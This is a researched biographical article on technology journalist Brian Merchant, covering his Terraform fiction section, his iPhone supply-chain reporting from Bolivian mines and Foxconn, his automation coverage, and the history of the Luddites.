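# Brian Merchant: technology journalist and historian of the Luddites

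## Merchant's career and his years at Motherboard

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist. He writes about automation, artificial intelligence and the large technology companies, especially how they affect people's work. He has written two books: *The One Device* (2017), a history of the iPhone, and *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s to defend their trades. He now publishes a newsletter also called *Blood in the Machine*.

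The Los Angeles Times hired Merchant as a technology columnist in January 2023. *LA Times hires Merchant as tech columnist* (Roush, 2023) reprints a memo in which the paper's business editor, Jeff Bercovici, told his staff that Merchant specialized in the intersection of technology, labor and the environment, and that his work had effects. Bercovici cited Merchant's reporting on how far Amazon had gone to court the oil industry, after which over 4,000 Amazon employees petitioned the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, for stronger action on climate change. Bercovici had reason to praise a new hire, and the order of events does not prove that the article caused the petition. Still, the example fairly represents what readers go to Merchant for, since it is an environmental story about a technology company in which the company's own workers play an important part.

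Merchant's early work was mostly about the environment. Around 2011 and 2012 he was a freelance writer in Brooklyn and a contributing editor at TreeHugger, an environmental news site. He also ran a site called the Utopianist and wrote for Slate, Salon and GOOD, according to Grist's *Articles by Brian Merchant*. In *Keystone XL Tar Sands Pipeline Incoming*, written weeks after the Yellowstone pipeline spill of July 2011, he attacked the plan to pipe tar sands crude more than 1,600 miles from Alberta to the Gulf Coast. About a year later, he wrote for Grist about Vancouver's plan to become the greenest city in the world. He also wrote a column for GOOD about trying to help a Burmese refugee reach the United States, and The Innovation Show lists him as a co-author of *Occupying Wall Street*, a book about the protest movement.

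By November 2014 Merchant was an editor at Motherboard, Vice Media's science and technology publication, and he later became senior editor there. He published *The One Device* in June 2017. He then ran Automaton, a project on automation and the future of work at the technology site Gizmodo, and was later a senior editor at OneZero, the technology publication of the blogging platform Medium. He took a buyout there in April 2021, as Roush reported in *OneZero senior editor Merchant departs* (2021), and was already working on the Luddite book by then. He wrote a column for the Los Angeles Times from January 2023 until the paper laid him off in January 2024. Later that year he joined the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, as journalist in residence to study the business models of AI companies, according to Talking Biz News. He has worked full time on the newsletter since February 2025.

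### Motherboard and the start of Terraform

Merchant was a senior editor at Motherboard, according to his website. Motherboard was an online magazine and video channel with its own staff inside Vice. Derek Mead ran it for four years, until Jason Koebler took over as editor-in-chief in 2017, as Motherboard (2017) announced on its podcast. Motherboard later closed amid Vice's troubles. Koebler and three colleagues left after Vice's bankruptcy sale and founded 404 Media, TheWrap reported. In February 2024, Vice Media said it would stop publishing on Vice.com and lay off several hundred people, according to the Associated Press report *Vice Media, once valued at $5.7 billion, is shutting down Vice.com* (2024).

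Merchant founded Terraform, Motherboard's section for short speculative fiction, with Claire L. Evans, a musician who was Motherboard's futures editor. Speculative fiction changes some feature of the present world, often a technology, and follows the consequences. Terraform opened on November 17, 2014 with Bruce Sterling's "The Brain Dump", Cory Doctorow's "Huxleyed Into the Full Orwell" and Evans's own "The Overview Effect"; Publishers Weekly also lists a fourth story, by Adam Rothstein. The editors planned to publish one new piece a week. They offered 20 cents a word for stories of up to 2,000 words, as Locus reported in *Terraform Launch*, so a story of the maximum length would earn $400.

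The idea began with an experiment by Motherboard's publisher that touched on science fiction, Merchant said in the Los Angeles Public Library's *In Conversation With Claire L. Evans and Brian Merchant*. He added that Motherboard "had a lot of freedom to be pretty weird." He and Evans ran the section partly like a news desk. If there was a big story about Uber, Evans said, they would look for someone to write fiction about what it might lead to, often at short notice, which is one reason the stories were short. They also recruited reporters such as Sam Biddle, who had covered Silicon Valley for Gawker's site Valleywag. Merchant reasoned that someone who has reported carefully on a technology will imagine it differently from someone whose first aim is to build a fictional world.

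### Fiction as a model

In a launch essay for Motherboard, *Why We Terraformed a New Home for Future Fiction*, Evans and Merchant argued, among other things, that short stories suited the internet, though hardly anyone shared them there. Terraform would put them in the same feed as the news, with a story about autonomous machines in a week of drone news, or one about a sweltering near future when climate change was in the headlines.

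They compared science fiction to engineering. A programmer tests code by running it, and an engineer builds a model to learn whether a building will stand or an airplane will fly. In their account, a science fiction writer does the same with society by changing a few key variables in the present world and letting it run for a few years or a few million. They wrote that the result "may or may not tell us anything meaningful about the future" but is a very good mirror of the present.

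The comparison between stories and models is partly right. A disciplined story, like a model, can isolate an effect by changing one thing and holding the rest steady. But a model airplane can crash against its builder's wishes because air and gravity determine the result, whereas an author chooses what happens in a story. If the author has misjudged how a company or a crowd would behave, nothing corrects the mistake, so the outcome only records what the author already believes. That is a reason to prefer the editors' modest claim that fiction is a mirror to the claim that it is a test, though the editors did not always keep to it. In *Terraform Is Back With a Book* (2022), Merchant and Evans looked back over the years since the launch and joked that "the bad futures came right on time."

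### The anthology and two of its stories

That post announced an anthology, *Terraform: Watch/Worlds/Burn*, which MCD, an imprint of Farrar, Straus and Giroux, published in August 2022. Terraform had gone dormant after about six years, and the editors revived it with a new story every week ahead of the book's release. M. L. Clark, who reviewed the anthology for the speculative fiction magazine Strange Horizons, counted 51 stories. "Watch" is about surveillance by companies and states, "Worlds" about virtual realities and other dimensions, and "Burn" about climate change, war and police violence. Many of the writers name real companies, including Amazon, Slack, McDonald's and Uber.

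Paul Ford's *One Day, I Will Die on Mars*, first published a week after Terraform's launch, is set in a near-future New York where Uber has grown from a ride service into the operator of most of the city's transport and deliveries. Three narrators take turns. The first is a customer, stuck at home waiting for a sofa, who needs special cat food. The smallest bag is 18 ounces too heavy for the cheap delivery drones, so it has to be delivered by hand at four times the usual price. The second is Uber's software, which looks for "an optimal revenue path" and picks a delivery worker with an acceptable rating. The third is that worker, who has had two bad reviews in a row and cannot risk another.

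The delivery then goes wrong for reasons outside the worker's control. The nearest distribution center is out of the cat food. The trains have stopped for repairs to the seawall, and a rental bicycle costs 40 times the normal rate, so the worker carries a 25-pound bag over a bridge on foot. The customer, who is paying $200, complains in public. Uber's software cannot speed up the delivery without raising costs, so it emails the customer a promise that the worker's poor performance will go on a permanent record, because in 91 percent of such cases a promise of punishment settles the complaint. The worker's motto, taken from a sign at the distribution center, is "NOT THEIR PROBLEM. MY PROBLEM." The worker gets no tip, one star and three days without deliveries, but still plans to found a startup.

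Fiction lets Ford show the view from all three places at once. The customer never learns about the bicycles or the trains, and the worker never learns of the calculation behind the penalty. A reporter could interview both of them and still have no access to the reasoning in between. Ford's readers see in a few lines how that reasoning shifts the burden of a flooded city to the person with the least power to refuse it.

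Lewis and Berlow (2014), in *Terraform, November 24, 2014*, reviewed the story side by side for the magazine Tangent Online and interpreted it differently. C. D. Lewis called it a "strangely uplifting tale of triumph" over everyday adversity, while noting the bleakness of a world with one monopoly. Joshua Berlow read it as a rejection of the old promise that networked computers would make cities more efficient. Both readings have support in the text.

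The anthology opens with "Busy", a new story by the novelist Omar El Akkad. An oil crash has wiped out a third of the country's blue-collar jobs, and the government has responded with "entropy mills", where three and a half million people a day produce random numbers for the minimum wage. Some have their fingerprints scanned, while others listen to Mozart as electrodes turn their brain activity into digits. The law requires every company that uses random numbers to buy them from a mill. A gram of cesium would supply better ones, but the narrator, a maintenance technician whose father spent 31 years in the mill, remarks that cesium "won't feed three and a half million families." On his first service call, the technician reprograms the central machine to produce only zeros the next day.

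El Akkad asks whether a wage is enough when the worker knows the work is pointless, and he gives reasons for both answers. The mills feed people but also humiliate them. The technician's sabotage will presumably cost millions of families their only income, though the story ends before that happens.

### How much of this was about labor

In the library interview, Merchant connected "Busy" with his own research on the Luddites, who, he said, smashed machinery "because it was degrading their livelihoods". He said Doctorow had written the anthology's introduction, on science fiction as a Luddite literature, without knowing about that research. Terraform seems to have begun with a broader subject than labor. The examples in its 2014 launch essay are drones, acidic oceans, quantum robots and mind-controlled prosthetics, and work is not one of the anthology's three headings. Work comes up often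 in the stories, as with Ford's courier, El Akkad's mills and the employee of a factory for animal videos in Laurie Penny's "Blue Monday", but as one consequence of technology among many. Merchant made the connection to the Luddites in 2022, after writing about them for more than a year.

His reading of "Busy" has also changed with the news. In January 2026 he ran the story again in his newsletter, and in the introduction to El Akkad's *Busy* (2026) he called it a snapshot of an "AI-addled America" and a prescient look at slop, the common word for mass-produced AI output. The mills in the story do resemble this, since they exist to feed a machine meaningless data, but the jobs disappear in an oil crash and El Akkad never mentions AI. The story works as a mirror, as the launch essay described, and readers see in it whatever is happening at the time, so "prescient" is too strong.

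### What the stories could do for a reporter

Clark's review in Strange Horizons is appreciative but has reservations about the collection's basic design. Clark found most of the stories slight, each just long enough to raise one what-if. Some of the strongest hardly involve explicit technology, such as E. Lily Yu's "The Wretched and the Beautiful", about aliens who arrive as refugees. The collection also leans heavily toward the United States. Its main weakness as a book is the tie to the news that set Terraform apart from other fiction magazines, since stories written to match a week's headlines risk aging quickly. Clark's example was Sterling's "The Brain Dump", a playful 2014 piece about anarchist hackers that was harder to take in after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

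Merchant told the library that the dystopias that followed the 2008 financial crash, chiefly *The Walking Dead*, were lazy because they skipped to the end of the world without explaining why it had ended. Ford's story does well by that standard, since the reader can follow each step that leads to the worker's penalty. "Busy" is weaker because it covers its catastrophe in a sentence or two, and El Akkad is mainly interested in what comes after.

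Evans valued such fiction for creating an emotional connection to events, which made them "feel less abstract". Merchant spoke of learning to anticipate a development emotionally. He had already worried in *Getting Samy Out of Burma*, the refugee column in GOOD, that even a powerful true story would fail to sink in with readers who heard too many of them. Fiction is one remedy for that, and a handful of reviews, the only evidence available, suggest that it worked on some readers.

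Ford invented the 91 percent figure, and the story cannot establish that anything in it happens. A reporter making the same claim about the real Uber would need internal documents, or matching accounts from many couriers of how they lost their shifts. The story does give such a reporter a question, who bears the loss when a delivery fails, and some idea of where to look. Tim Maughan's "Flyover Country", which Terraform published in November 2016, imagines that Foxconn, the company that assembles iPhones in China, has moved its factories to the United States, according to the summary on Turn and Work's *Publication* page on Merchant's newsletter. It raises the question of what life is like in Foxconn's factories, which a reporter could investigate at the existing ones. Merchant went to China to see one for *The One Device*.

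## Reporting from the mines and factories behind the iPhone

The Foxconn plant was one of many places Merchant reported from for *The One Device*. He spent two years on the book, trying to trace the iPhone back to its materials and to the people who mined them, designed the phone and assembled it. In his own summary of the book, he mentions Apple's headquarters, the driest place on earth and a pit of toxic electronic waste in Kenya.

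He also wanted to replace a familiar story in which Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, invented the phone alone. Merchant wrote that Jobs "did not invent it", in a passage Tillotson quotes in *Book review and Highlights*, but credited Jobs as the project's curator and editor. In *The Inevitability of the iPhone*, Begley (2017) highlighted Merchant's description of the phone as a "container ship" of earlier inventions. By 2007, FingerWorks had developed multitouch keyboards, Nokia's phones could play music and run apps, and IBM had launched and abandoned a smartphone, the Simon. The Simon was the size of a brick, and Frank Canova, the engineer behind it, told Merchant it had come too early.

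### What is in the phone

In June 2016 Merchant bought a new iPhone 6 in Manhattan and sent it to David Michaud, a mining consultant who runs the firm 911 Metallurgist. According to Vice's *Everything That's Inside Your iPhone*, which Merchant adapted from the book, scientists at a metallurgy laboratory weighed the phone at 129 grams and dropped a 55-kilogram hammer on it from 1.1 meters, and the battery caught fire. An industrial blender could not break up the remains, so the scientists screened and separated the pieces and ground them to a fine powder. Merchant wrote in *Were the raw materials in your iPhone mined by children*, an op-ed for the Los Angeles Times, that they then identified the elements by mass spectrometry, X-ray fluorescence and infrared analysis.

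Aluminum, mostly from the case, weighed 31 grams, nearly a quarter of the phone's weight. Carbon, oxygen and iron were the next most abundant elements. Silicon from the microchips and copper from the wiring made up about 6 percent each, and cobalt from the battery a little over 5 percent. The phone also contained 0.66 grams of tin, in the solder that holds the components in place, and 0.014 grams of gold. All the metal was worth about one dollar, and the gold accounted for 56 percent of that. The aluminum was worth about seven cents at the price Michaud quoted, a dollar a pound.

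Michaud then used data from mining operations around the world to estimate that miners would have to dig about 34 kilograms of ore for one phone. Ninety-two percent of that ore yields scarce metals that make up only 5 percent of the phone's weight.

Gold mines use cyanide to dissolve gold out of rock, and Michaud estimated how much they use for each phone. He put the usual dose at 1,136 grams per ton of ore and attributed up to 18 of the 34 kilograms of ore to gold. Multiplying 0.018 tons by 1,136 gives 20.4 grams of cyanide per phone, which Vice printed as 20.5.

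The laboratory measured the metals, but Michaud calculated the amounts of rock and cyanide from industry averages. Getting 0.014 grams of gold from 18 kilograms of ore implies a yield of just under 0.8 grams per ton. If the ore were twice as rich, half as much would be needed, along with half as much cyanide at the same dose. Recycled gold would need no new ore. Merchant also multiplied the 34 kilograms by the billion iPhones sold by 2016 to get 34 billion kilograms of rock. That treats every model as an iPhone 6, although Michaud noted that the iPhone 5 had contained more gold. All these rock and cyanide figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

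### Following the tin from Cerro Rico

Chemical analysis cannot show which mine a phone's tin came from, so Merchant started from a mine. In July 2016 he went to Cerro Rico, a mountain above the Bolivian city of Potosí whose silver financed the Spanish empire. Around 15,000 people still worked there, digging out tin, zinc, lead and a little silver. He went in with his Motherboard colleague Jason Koebler, who translated, and a guide named Maria, a schoolteacher who led tours of what she called the safe parts. The tunnel was at about 15,000 feet and, for stretches, only four feet high. Both men grew anxious and turned back in less than half an hour.

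Bolivia's state mining company nominally owns the mountain, but the miners work in loose cooperatives and draw no pay from the state. They might make $50 each on a good day and nothing on a bad one. The tin's route to Apple begins when they sell their ore to local processors. Merchant cites no document for this stage, which is unsurprising in such an informal trade.

The processors smelt small quantities themselves and ship the rest to larger plants. Tin goes north to the state-run smelter, EM Vinto, or to a private one, OMSA. Merchant relied on interviews with miners and industry analysts for this part of his account. Tom Mulqueen of the International Tin Research Institute told him that "some tin does flow from Potosi", though its share had declined somewhat.

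Apple itself listed the smelters EM Vinto and OMSA in its supplier report of December 2016. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law of 2010, requires public companies to disclose where they get tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, because trade in those metals had funded war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Nobody can trace tin from a smelter to a particular phone. Smelters mix ore from many mines, and Bolivian tin also comes from Oruro and La Paz. Apple buys few raw materials directly, and its suppliers have suppliers of their own. Apple's tin also came from elsewhere, including the mud pits of Bangka Island in Indonesia. Merchant told his readers there was "a good chance" that their iPhones held tin from Cerro Rico, but he gives neither Potosí's share of the smelters' tin nor the smelters' share of Apple's, and he would have needed both to support the claim. He did establish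 that in 2016 Apple's supply chain included a smelter that took tin from Potosí.

His evidence on child labor is more indirect. He reported that as many as 3,000 children were believed to work in Cerro Rico, and cited a 2005 study by UNICEF, the International Labour Organization and Bolivia's statistics institute that found 7,000 children in the mines of Potosí, Oruro and La Paz. Maria told him that children worked in the deepest and narrowest places. But he describes no children working in the tunnel, and the study was 11 years old when he visited. The evidence is strong that children had mined in the region, but weaker that they mined the tin Apple's suppliers were buying in 2016.

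### Apple's reply

Apple declined Merchant's requests for on-the-record interviews while he was writing the book. When he asked again for the Vice article, in the summer of 2017, a spokesperson replied that Apple had removed EM Vinto as a supplier "earlier this year". The article's opening note places the removal after the book's publication, but Apple gave neither a date nor a reason. It said it had also dropped 22 smelters in 2016, before the book was published.

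Merchant had some grounds for suspecting a connection. After the Washington Post reported on children in Congolese cobalt mines in 2016, Apple promised to investigate. It suspended purchases from the country's small hand-dug mines only after Sky News showed footage of children at work. The book may have had a similar effect, but Apple's statement does not prove it.

In December 2016 Apple listed EM Vinto as "compliant" under its third-party audit system. In its reply to Merchant, Apple described these audits as a way for smelters to manage risks "in their own operations". A smelter could presumably pass such an audit while buying ore from a mine where children worked. Apple did look beyond the smelters to some extent. In a passage mainly about Congo in its filing for 2016, Apple said it had worked to ensure the review of over 1,300 reports on smelters, refiners and mines.

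Apple (2025) stated that all the tin smelters it had identified had taken part in an outside audit. That figure measures only the smelters' participation, not conditions at the mines that supply them. 9to5Mac reported that Apple, in its filing for 2025, found no reasonable basis for concluding that its smelters had financed armed groups in or around Congo. A Bolivian mine with no armed groups would not affect that finding, however dangerous it was. Merchant wanted Apple to spend more of its $256 billion in cash on investigating the mines.

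Cerro Rico is still dangerous. A former teenage miner told Merchant in 2016 that more than 15 miners died there every year. DW's *Bolivia's new silver rush, a dangerous mining boom* cites government figures showing that at least 32 miners died across the whole department of Potosí in January and February 2026. Silver had risen from under $20 an ounce to around $87 in four years, and tin had tripled in price. Young men have come for wages of around $1,000 a month, more than twice Bolivia's minimum wage. They have no health insurance and no safety equipment beyond helmets. Cooperative members who once dug for themselves now hire others, an arrangement that the mining researcher Hector Cordova called "a state of near slavery".

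### Inside Foxconn's Longhua plant

Longhua, outside Shenzhen, is Foxconn's best-known factory. In 2010, by Merchant's count, 14 workers there killed themselves. He said in a WMUK radio interview, *What You Need To Know About Foxconn* (2017), that he went there in 2016 to find out what Apple and Foxconn had changed since then.

Foxconn rarely lets journalists in. According to the New York Journal of Books review, *The One Device*, Merchant told a guard he needed a bathroom, then slipped away and wandered around the complex. The reviewer called the visit an investigative coup. But in the South China Morning Post review, *everything you need to know about the iPhone's history*, the reviewer thought Merchant had wasted the opportunity, since he observed little more than that factories can be unpleasant and that this one was perhaps less so than he had expected.

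One worker told Merchant that her job was to polish 1,700 iPhone screens in a 12-hour day, which allows about 25 seconds for each without breaks. Others described being publicly humiliated for a mistake or a missed quota. Merchant told WMUK that wages had risen a little since 2010 and that the plant now had counselors, but that aggressive supervisors still pushed workers hard. The people he interviewed also told him of another suicide a couple of months before his visit.

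Merchant spoke with several workers, a tiny sample for a plant this size, and they were the ones willing to talk to a foreign reporter. The size of the workforce is also uncertain. Merchant said Longhua was believed to house up to 450,000 workers, who ate and slept on site. Schmitz (2012), a radio correspondent whom Foxconn allowed onto the factory floor, put the workforce at 240,000, of whom nearly 50,000 lived on campus. The four years between the visits could explain some of the gap, but Merchant's figure is best read as an upper limit.

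China Labor Watch, a labor rights group, has since gathered much fuller evidence at another iPhone plant, Foxconn Zhengzhou. For *Apple's Dependence on China in Its Supply Chain* (2025), its investigators took jobs on the production lines and talked to 102 workers. The plant employed between 150,000 and 200,000 people during the 2025 peak season and mainly made the iPhone 17. More than half the workforce were dispatch workers, whom labor agencies hire and send to the factory, although Chinese law caps their share at 10 percent. In the peak months, employees generally worked 70 to 130 hours of overtime, well over the legal monthly limit of 36.

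The investigators also found that the pay system discourages workers from leaving. For each hour worked, a dispatch worker earning 25 yuan an hour receives 12 yuan in that month's pay. The factory withholds the other 13 until the end of the following month, and pays it only if the worker is still there after the 25th. Someone who worked 250 hours in a month would lose 3,250 yuan, about $455, by leaving before then. China Labor Watch argues that this may amount to forced labor under international standards. The evidence is in contracts and pay slips, which a visitor walking through the plant would not have seen.

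The investigators found no underage workers, whereas in 2019 they had identified some at the same plant, and many workers valued Foxconn for paying on time. But verbal abuse by supervisors remained common, and supervisors punished workers by denying them the overtime they needed to live on. Merchant heard similar accounts at Longhua nine years earlier. However, Zhengzhou is a different factory, and China Labor Watch, which campaigns on these issues, did not use a random sample, so the comparison cannot measure how much Longhua has changed.

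### Who wanted a keyboard

Merchant's account of the iPhone's design depended on people's memories. Apple did not cooperate, and he interviewed mostly former employees. They also told him about working conditions. In Marketplace's *Looking back at the birth of the iPhone, 10 years later* (2017), he described round-the-clock work, shouting matches and trash that piled up because only people with security clearance could enter. The engineer Andy Grignon told him that the iPhone was the reason he was divorced, and others told him similar things about their own lives.

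On June 13, 2017, a week before the book's publication, The Verge ran an excerpt that caused more trouble. It covered the choice between a touchscreen and physical keys. Tony Fadell, who had run Apple's iPod division, told Merchant that the marketing chief, Phil Schiller, kept demanding a physical keyboard after everyone else had accepted the touchscreen. Fadell said Jobs threw Schiller out of a meeting and told him to get with the program or get out.

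Schiller tweeted that this was not true. The next day Fadell did too, adding that he had asked the writer to correct the record. Farber (2017) noted in *Apple Exec Denies iPhone Story in Book* that Fadell's tweet did not make clear whether he was denying the events or the quotations. A person close to Fadell said Fadell had been promised approval of his quotes and had never approved these, according to Business Insider's *A top Apple executive is denying an unflattering story*. Merchant stood by the story, saying he had recorded the interview and that a second source with direct knowledge had confirmed the anecdote.

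John Gruber, an Apple blogger who had written several posts questioning the book, concluded in Daring Fireball's *Brian Merchant Has Tony Fadell on Tape* (2017) that Fadell had said exactly what Merchant quoted and now wanted to take it back. But a recording of the interview cannot show what happened in a meeting more than a decade earlier, and Merchant acknowledged that he "wasn't in the room".

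The argument over a hardware keyboard probably did happen. Fadell had already said publicly that Apple discussed one, as MacRumors reported in *Apple discussed putting a hardware keyboard on the iPhone* (2012). He still talks about heated debates on the subject, according to the summary of a later podcast, Lenny's Newsletter's *Father of the iPod and iPhone on building taste, judgment, and creativity*. But the evidence for Schiller's part in the argument comes from Fadell, who has withdrawn the account, and from a source Merchant did not name.

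Merchant had reason to be careful with Fadell. The same excerpt includes a former Apple executive's warning "not to believe a single word Tony Fadell says", which 9to5Mac's *'One Device' book excerpt teases details of iPhone origin story* (2017) reprinted. Yet in the keyboard passage, Merchant wrote in his own voice that Schiller wanted hard buttons and "became the lone holdout", before quoting Fadell. Attributing those sentences to Fadell as well would have weakened the story very little.

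### How reviewers received the book

*The One Device* was one of six books shortlisted for the Financial Times and McKinsey business book award, Roush (2017) reported in *Business Book of the Year shortlist is announced*. Reviewers mostly admired the chapters on Apple's engineers. Lev Grossman, who had covered the company for years, wrote in the New York Times that Merchant told a far richer story than he had seen before, in a review excerpted on Book Marks' *The One Device*. Grossman also complained of filler and a "ghastly time-traveling habit", such as going back to Han dynasty compasses to explain a sensor. Kirkus Reviews' *The One Device* found parts of the book "a little scattershot" but credited Merchant with facing up to the conditions in Chinese factories.

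Reviewers were divided on the reporting trips. The New York Journal of Books reviewer thought most of them, including the one to Bolivia, got in the way of the story, but made an exception for Shenzhen. The Guardian's reviewer, also excerpted on Book Marks, was more interested in the moral consequences of the phone, and thought a wide-ranging history like this one began to address them.

In *The World's Hottest Gadget*, a review for the Wall Street Journal, Rose (2017) called the story compelling, "even addictive", but found the prose uneven and the organization "highly idiosyncratic". He also noted wryly that Merchant and Koebler "freak out" in the mine and head for daylight within 20 minutes, and that Merchant loses his nerve again inside the Shenzhen complex. This criticism matters more for the factory, where a longer stay might have shown Merchant how the work was organized and paid.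 In Bolivia, the link to Apple depended on a published list of smelters and on interviews about where the ore went, so more time underground would have added little to the evidence.

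## From reporting on automation to a history of the Luddites

In 2014, two years before he went to Longhua, Merchant spent much of Labor Day reading about the Luddites, then published an essay on Motherboard called "You've Got Luddites All Wrong". Newspapers were using the word for people who opposed fracking or disliked paying by smartphone. Merchant replied that the real Luddites were skilled textile workers who understood the machines well and broke them to pressure employers. He took this from sociologists and historians and did no archival research of his own. In *The Real History of the Luddites*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, he dated his interest in the subject to that essay.

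In 2014 Merchant still wrote about automation in a way he later rejected. In sentences that didn't mention employers, he warned of a time "when robots and algorithms usurp their employment" and told readers that nearly half the world's jobs were "poised to fall to automation".

### Automaton

Merchant ran Automaton at Gizmodo in 2019. In his opening statement, *Introducing Automaton*, he promised two articles a week. He saw "great promise" in machines that could pick strawberries or answer angry customers, if the people who depended on those jobs had something else to live on. He also defended the Luddites, saying they had broken machines out of tactical necessity.

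That June, he set out the project's central claim in a Gizmodo article headlined "'Robots' Are Not 'Coming for Your Job'—Management Is". He listed headlines about job-stealing robots from CNN, the New York Times, Vice and Gizmodo itself, and admitted he had used the phrase too. He objected that it hides management's decision to automate, so nobody seems to be to blame and workers can only brace themselves. When people recognize that an executive is buying software to cut the budget by 15 percent, they can ask whether the software works and who will lose out.

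There is little doubt that managers decide whether to automate, but it is harder to show that they could have decided otherwise. Merchant conceded that executives answer to shareholders and may feel they have no choice. A company that refuses to automate may lose customers to one that does, and its workers may lose their jobs anyway. In that case, the choice that matters belongs to lawmakers or to a union strong enough to bargain with the whole industry.

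### The case of self-checkout

Merchant had already reported a case in detail in a March 2019 Gizmodo article about supermarket self-checkout. He drew on the sociologist Christopher Andrews, who had collected the manufacturers' sales material. One manufacturer, NCR, told stores that a lane costing about $30,000 would pay for itself in 12 to 18 months. Another, Optimal Robotics, said four machines with one attendant would save about 150 hours of labor a week. Four lanes at NCR's price cost $120,000, and 150 hours a week is 7,800 hours a year, so the two claims are consistent if a cashier's work cost the store roughly $10 to $15 an hour.

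Alexandra Mateescu, an ethnographer at the research institute Data & Society, told Merchant that the cashiers she studied in stores with self-checkout were short-staffed and faced long lines. But managers raised the quota of shoppers they wanted to use the machines. One attendant might watch six machines while fixing errors, calming customers and looking out for theft. Mateescu said these outcomes were not inevitable but "shaped by management decisions".

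The best evidence for this is that stores with similar machines made different choices. IKEA removed its self-checkouts in 2012, and Walmart put a system called Scan and Go into 150 stores in 2018 and dropped it a few months later. But Andrews suggested that competition from low-wage, nonunion chains might push supermarkets to automate further.

Merchant is less convincing on whether stores gained from self-checkout. He suggested that it might be "a flat-out money-loser", then concluded that it stays because it saves just enough money, but he had no store's accounts to show which was true. He cited a study that put losses from theft at 4 percent, double the usual rate. Saving 150 hours of work a week at $15 an hour is worth $2,250, so the extra 2 percent lost to theft would cancel the saving only if the four machines handled more than about $112,000 of goods a week.

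Later research supports Merchant's account of the work. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of frontline retail workers, found that cashiers who monitored self-checkout had to enforce rules against customers and took on a more adversarial role. MIT Sloan reported that the economist Daron Acemoglu calls such machines "so-so" technology, which cuts some costs without making a business much more productive.

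### Amazon and the oil companies

In February 2019, Merchant wrote a survey for Gizmodo of how Google, Microsoft and Amazon were selling AI and automation to oil producers. He noted that the deals were not secret and that trade journals had covered many of them.

His April follow-up for Gizmodo, *Amazon Is Aggressively Pursuing Big Oil*, drew on new evidence from inside the company. He had seen a presentation from a February 2017 sales meeting, "Positioning for Success in Oil & Gas", billed as teaching staff how to achieve "long term entrenchment" in the industry. He had also seen a 2018 database of dozens of oil and gas accounts, including ExxonMobil, Chevron and Saudi Arabia's Aramco. The database mixed existing clients with ones Amazon hoped to win, so a listed company was not necessarily a customer. Merchant contrasted these documents with Amazon's promise to run its data centers entirely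 on renewable energy. The company had reported reaching 50 percent in January 2018, and he found no new clean-energy deals for the data centers since 2016. Amazon did not reply to his questions.

The Los Angeles Times memo that Roush reprinted correctly said that more than 4,000 Amazon workers signed a climate petition after this article. Romano (2019) reported the count in *Nearly 4,500 Amazon employees challenge company to lead on climate-change policies* two days after the letter went online, and Data Center Dynamics later put the total at about 8,700.

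But the campaign began before the exposé. Romano reported that a small group of employees who owned Amazon shares had proposed a climate resolution in December 2018 and then met company leaders about it. Merchant mentioned their proposal in the exposé. In Gizmodo's *6,000 Amazon Employees, Including a VP and Directors*, he wrote that employees began circulating the letter on the Monday of the week it appeared. The exposé came out that week, so they had probably drafted most of the letter before they could read the exposé.

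Gizmodo's *3,500 Amazon Employees Challenge Jeff Bezos to Take Real Action* called the investigation "at least one of the catalyzing events". The letter is better evidence of Merchant's influence. Its signers asked Amazon to stop building custom tools for oil and gas extraction and cited his earlier article on the subject. His reporting supported one of their demands and may have brought in signatures, but employees had started the campaign without him.

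### Who the Luddites were

The Luddites worked in several textile trades. Framework knitters in and around Nottinghamshire made stockings and lace. Croppers in Yorkshire smoothed woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, and weavers in Lancashire made cotton cloth on hand looms. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, a probably fictional apprentice who had supposedly smashed his master's knitting frame with a hammer.

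The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811. On December 15 the London Statesman reported that 20,000 textile workers had lost their jobs, that workers had broken 900 lace frames and that the government had sent six regiments to Nottingham. Kyle Chayka quotes the newspaper in his New Yorker review of Merchant's book. Portside also carries the review, under the title *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I.*

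The knitting frame was more than 200 years old, and the Nottinghamshire knitters earned their living on it. They objected to how some owners used it. Workers could use wide frames to make large pieces of fabric for cut-ups, cheap stockings made of two pieces joined together instead of one continuous knit. Some owners also paid low wages, or paid in goods instead of money. Luddites broke those owners' frames and spared others in the same room, according to an essay in The Baffler that Boucher (2022) quotes. Knitters usually rented their frames, so one workshop could hold frames belonging to several owners.

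The Yorkshire croppers had a different problem, because shearing frames did their work with far fewer people. Better pay on the new machines would not have saved most of their jobs.

In Lancashire, a weaver's weekly pay fell from 25 shillings in 1800 to 14 in 1811. Machines were only part of the cause. Power looms were still rare, and the war with Napoleon had disrupted exports and helped push up the price of food.

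Workers sought legal protection both before and during the machine-breaking. They asked for higher wages and limits on machinery, and one proposal would have taxed every yard of machine-made cloth. A bill to protect them failed in the House of Lords, and the law banned trade unions. In an 1812 letter, Luddites declared themselves against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", meaning machinery that harmed ordinary people.

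Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offense in 1812, over the objections of the poet Lord Byron, who sat in the House of Lords. The government sent 12,000 troops, a figure Merchant took from the historian Eric Hobsbawm in 2014. According to California Review of Books' *Blood in the Machine*, more soldiers were in the region than were fighting France. That exaggerates Hobsbawm's comparison, which was with the army the Duke of Wellington took to Portugal in 1808.

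The best-known Yorkshire leader was George Mellor, a cropper from Huddersfield. William Horsfall, a local mill owner, had mounted cannons to defend his machines and talked of riding through Luddite blood. Horsfall was shot dead in April 1812, and a court convicted Mellor of the murder. The authorities hanged Mellor in January 1813, at the age of 23. They hanged another 14 men on a single day that month, and the movement did not recover.

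### From archive to story

*Blood in the Machine* came out in September 2023, during the Hollywood writers' strike. Merchant tells the history in short scenes that follow Mellor, Byron, the Prince Regent and Robert Blincoe, an orphan who went to work in a cotton mill at seven. Gavin Mueller, a media scholar who had written his own book on the Luddites, reviewed it for the New York Times, and Business Standard reprinted the review as *The Luddites of Big Tech*. Mueller said that Merchant drew on "an immense trove" of archival material and on earlier histories. In a favorable review, *We should all be Luddites now*, Karpf wrote that the story was uncontroversial among specialists but that Merchant used it in a new way.

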